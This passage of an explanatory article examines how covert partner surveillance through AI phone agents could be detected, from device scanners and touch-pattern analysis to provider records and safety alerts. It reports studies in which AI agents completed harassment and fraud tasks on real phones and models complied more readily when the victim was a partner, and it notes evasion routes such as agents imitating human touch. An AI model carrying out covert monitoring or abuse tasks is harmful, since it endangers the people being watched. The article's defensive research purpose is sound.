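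In the first six months, 44 clients brought 105 devices, and ISDi scanned 75 of them. Consultants found potential spyware, a compromised account or a setting that an abuser could exploit for 23 clients. They found some of these problems by hand, so the figure isn't the scanner's success rate. The clients were also from one city and had already sought help, so the figure doesn't show how common such problems are among survivors.

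### Why a list of bad apps misses an agent

ISDi works well for an app such as mSpy, whose presence on the phone is a reason for concern. Havron and colleagues take a different approach to apps that the client wants to keep, because an abuser may have changed their settings. Google Maps, for example, can send someone's location to a partner. A phone agent raises the same problem. ISDi would show that the agent is on Nadia's phone, but she may use it every day, so its presence alone would not show that someone is monitoring her through it.

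Adding all agents to the list of risky apps would alarm many people who had set up their own, and wouldn't show which ones a partner controlled. It would also miss monitoring through a shared account, which may not change anything on the phone. The consultant would have to work with Nadia to check the agent's account, connected devices and history.

Havron and colleagues already use step-by-step guides to check Google, Apple and social media accounts, and they have to update the guides whenever a company changes its settings. In several cases, a client looked at the list of devices that had opened her Facebook or Gmail account and recognised one as the abuser's, which a scanner could not have done.

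### Noticing who is using the phone

A detector could also look for the person misusing the phone instead of the app they use. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an Android prototype called AID, which records when someone other than the owner seems to be using the phone and does something risky, such as changing a password or looking through private messages.

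AID needs both signs because either one alone can be harmless. Nadia may lend a friend her phone to watch a video, and she sometimes changes her own passwords. In the researchers' comparison, a method that only checked who was using the phone wrongly flagged 18.1 per cent of harmless use. AID's rate was 7.0 per cent in a controlled study with 27 people. It fell to 1.6 per cent when AID reported the three most likely actions instead of one, although someone then has to work out which of the three took place.

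AID might record Daniel setting up an agent on Nadia's phone or asking it a question there. It would probably miss a task he started from another device, because nobody would be holding her phone. It analyses its data on the phone and doesn't need access to messages or screen contents. It also disguises itself so that an abuser won't notice it. This could protect Nadia, but Daniel might also want to use a hidden app that records how someone uses a phone.

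### Hiding private fields from agents

Developers can limit what an app reveals to software that reads the screen. According to Android Developers' *Enhancing Android Security*, a developer can mark part of a screen as sensitive with one line of code. Android then hides that part from every accessibility service that isn't declared as an accessibility tool, and stops those services from tapping there. A screen reader such as TalkBack can still read it aloud.

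A malware developer could falsely declare an app to be an accessibility tool. Google says its store rejects such apps and Play Protect blocks them on users' phones. This makes the accessibility label harder to abuse, but only if Play Protect is switched on and detects the false claim. Xu and colleagues expect some malware to get past the store's review by loading its harmful code later.

Google presents the feature as part of Android 16, but Xu and colleagues had already found apps using it on Android 14. Only two of the 11 popular authenticator apps they tested used it to hide one-time codes. The cryptocurrency app Coinbase instead asks the user to shake the phone to approve an unfamiliar accessibility service. Malware can't do this, but someone holding the phone, such as Daniel, easily could.

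A messaging app could hide its conversations too if it also blocked screenshots, but then Nadia's own agent couldn't read them either. Hiding a field also doesn't alert her when someone tries to read it.

### Recognising an agent from inside an app

Google's Play Integrity service lets an app check whether other apps on the phone may be capturing the screen or controlling the device. A bank could use the result to hide an account balance until the user closes the other app. But the service reports only what an app may be able to do, so a remote-support tool, Nadia's agent and stalkerware could all set off the same warning.

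An app can also examine the taps it receives, which can reveal that an agent is operating the phone. Automated browsers often leave technical traces that identify them to websites. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, point out that a phone agent leaves no such traces because it uses the app's ordinary touch controls.

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, recorded people of different ages and several agents using 21 apps. They found three clear differences:

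- **Swipes.** People's fingers move in slight curves, while the agents swiped in straight lines.
- **Taps.** People usually touched the screen for 0.05 to 0.10 seconds. The agents' taps had almost no duration.
- **Pauses.** People often acted again almost at once. One agent typically paused for 5 to 10 seconds while its model chose the next step, and another for 50 to 80 seconds.

In social media apps, tap length alone distinguished people from unmodified agents with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Machine-learning programs that analysed swipes were about as accurate. When an agent imitates human touch, these signs become less reliable, so an app can't treat natural-looking taps as proof that a person made them. Faster models will also shorten agents' pauses. A service that only reads the screen can't be detected this way because it makes no touches.

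### Who authorised the agent?

Even a perfect detector of automated taps couldn't distinguish Nadia's task from Daniel's. Suppose her messaging app detects that an agent opened the chat with Tom at 3 a.m. Nadia may have asked for a summary of her messages every morning, or Daniel may have scheduled one for himself. WeChat could recognise the Doubao phone, but that didn't show whom the agent was acting for.

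Blocking every automated tap would stop both tasks, but it could lock out people who operate their phones by voice or with a switch. The app could instead keep its own log of when an agent opened it and let Nadia check whether she recognises the task.

### What the AI provider could see

The company that runs an agent's model may be able to connect events that look harmless on any one device. If it keeps records of sign-ins, devices and tasks, it could look for patterns like these:

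| Record | Pattern that might suggest monitoring | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins | An old tablet opens the agent's history every evening but never gives it a task | The user likes to read the answers on a larger screen |
| Devices | One person's phone gives all the tasks and another phone carries them out | A daughter helps her father use his phone |
| Times | The agent reads new messages every night at the same hour | The user wants a summary at breakfast |
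| Instructions | Someone repeatedly asks about one contact or about past journeys | The user is preparing an expense claim |

The company can analyse the first three kinds of record without reading what anyone wrote. The instructions reveal more about a task's purpose, but they contain private information, and checking how the agent carried them out may require screenshots. If the company inspected every task for signs of spying, it would read the messages of many people who weren't being spied on, as well as those of people like Tom. It would also have to keep records for longer to notice a pattern that develops over weeks.

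The company could intrude less by checking only devices and times by default, and looking at the content when the monitored person asks for help. This is harder if the agent on Nadia's phone uses Daniel's account, because the company would normally ask him for consent.

Automated checks could spare human reviewers from reading the tasks. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) provides 204 test cases for such checks on phone agents. Its risk categories include privacy violations and automating sensitive tasks without the user's awareness or approval. A checker would need information showing that the person giving the instructions isn't the phone's usual user to apply the second category to Nadia's case.

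Some agents have no provider that could check for covert monitoring. Sun and colleagues ran several open models on a single consumer graphics card. Someone who runs an agent this way controls the model, its standing instructions and any records.

### Would the model refuse to spy?

A model that refused to monitor a user's partner would prevent some misuse, and repeated refusals might alert its provider. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested a related kind of request. In December 2025, they sent each of six chatbots 1,600 requests to write messages in which an abuser justifies digital abuse, such as tracking someone or sharing intimate images.

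Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused less than 1 per cent of the abusive requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6 per cent. Claude complied with 9.25 per cent of the requests about tracking and monitoring, but no more than 1.75 per cent of those about any other kind of abuse.

The two stricter chatbots were also more lenient when the victim was a partner. The researchers wrote 300 pairs of requests that differed only in the victim, such as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often when the victim was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers favoured scenarios in which the chatbots had complied before, so these ratios may not hold for requests in general.

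All six chatbots refused almost every request that began with a notice that it would be judged under an EU directive on violence against women. An agent's developer could put a similar notice in its standing instructions. This might stop openly abusive requests, but it might not stop Daniel, who can ask what Tom wrote without saying why.

Prakash and colleagues asked four chatbots questions that might come from abusers, such as which spyware works on a particular iPhone. All four gave help that an abuser could use. Two of them, Ruth and Aimee, were made to support survivors, yet answered two-thirds of these questions. That result appears to rest on only six questions, and the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old. The chatbots also often treated parental control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them.

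Both studies tested what chatbots write, while Sun and colleagues tested what agents do on real phones, using tasks such as harassment and fraud. A person approved each step and stopped the final harmful action, such as sending an abusive comment.

| Model | Refused when first given the task (1,381 tasks) | Refused at some point on a real phone (50 tasks) | Completed the task on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|
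| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 0% | 96% |

When researchers asked GUI-Owl-1.5-8B to judge whether instructions were harmful, it recognised 68.8 per cent of the harmful ones, but it refused none when given the same kind of instructions as tasks. A model that calls stalking harmful in a conversation may therefore still carry it out on a phone.

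None of the study's six categories covers covert monitoring, so the results don't show how often an agent would refuse to spy on a partner. Refusals would probably be rare if the request looked ordinary. Most of the commercial models refused openly abusive tasks more often than fraud, which can look like ordinary messaging. The request "Summarise my chats with Tom" is identical whether Nadia or Daniel makes it. Newer models have replaced several of those in the table, but the same problem would apply to them.

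### Why most alerts could be wrong

Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alerts if covert monitoring were rare among the phones it checked. If 100 of 100,000 phones had an agent that someone was using for covert monitoring, a detector that found 95 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other phones would produce 95 correct alerts and 1,998 false ones.

In an invented example, a detector checks 100,000 phones, 100 of which are covertly monitored through an agent. It correctly flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900, or 1,998 phones. Only about 4.5 per cent of the 2,093 alerts are correct. The table compares this with two other invented cases, in which the detector also finds 95 per cent of covert uses.

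| Phones checked | Covert uses | Other phones wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 phones in general use | 100 | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| The same phones, with a better detector | 100 | 0.1% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 phones whose users have asked for help | 200 | 2% | 190 | 16 | 92% |

The same detector is far more useful on the phones of people who already suspect monitoring, because covert use is more common among those phones. This is a reason to offer scans to people who are worried rather than warn everyone the detector flags. The drawback is that someone who suspects nothing won't ask for a scan.

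False alerts could lead Nadia to accuse a partner who had done nothing, or a company to cut off a disabled person's agent. They would also take up the time of people who could help. A consultation in Havron and colleagues' study took between 30 minutes and two hours. At that rate, checking all 2,093 alerts from the first case would take more than 1,000 hours. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics for technology abuse in the United States.

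### What should follow an alert?

False alerts waste time, and a correct alert can be dangerous if Daniel sees it or notices a sudden change. Yang and colleagues therefore designed AID to save its findings for a meeting with a trained adviser instead of showing a warning immediately.

Many people would look for advice online first. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) took 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum about stalking and examined the answers from Google searches, Reddit threads and five chatbots. In the samples they checked by hand, 17.3 per cent of the web pages, 13.3 per cent of the threads and 19.6 per cent of the chatbot answers contained damaging advice.

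Much of the danger comes from advice that would be sensible after an ordinary hack. Changing a password, resetting a phone or blocking someone may alert an abuser or destroy evidence. Every chatbot in the study gave some advice that ignored the risk of escalation. The chatbots that Prakash and colleagues tested left out critical safety warnings in 60 per cent of their answers, even though the researchers had told the general-purpose models to put the user's safety first.

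An alert about an agent should therefore not include a button that immediately removes the agent. It should describe what the detector found and how uncertain the finding is. For example, Nadia's alert could read "Another device received your agent's answers," which she can check, but it should not tell her that her partner is spying on her, because that may be false.

In Havron and colleagues' procedure, the client discusses the findings with a professional who knows her history before anyone changes a setting. The two of them may decide to do nothing for now. One professional told the researchers that in some cases "it would be advantageous to leave the spyware on". The consultants also suggest photographing what they find before deleting it. Police and family courts in New York worked with these photographs, and several clients planned to use them in court.

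A photograph of an agent's settings may show that another device is connected, but not which tasks that device gave the agent. The provider's records might show the tasks, unless the provider deletes them before Nadia asks. Providers could let her ask them to preserve the records without notifying the other devices on the account. They would have to verify that she is the person who uses the phone, since Daniel could otherwise make the same request to find out what she had been doing.
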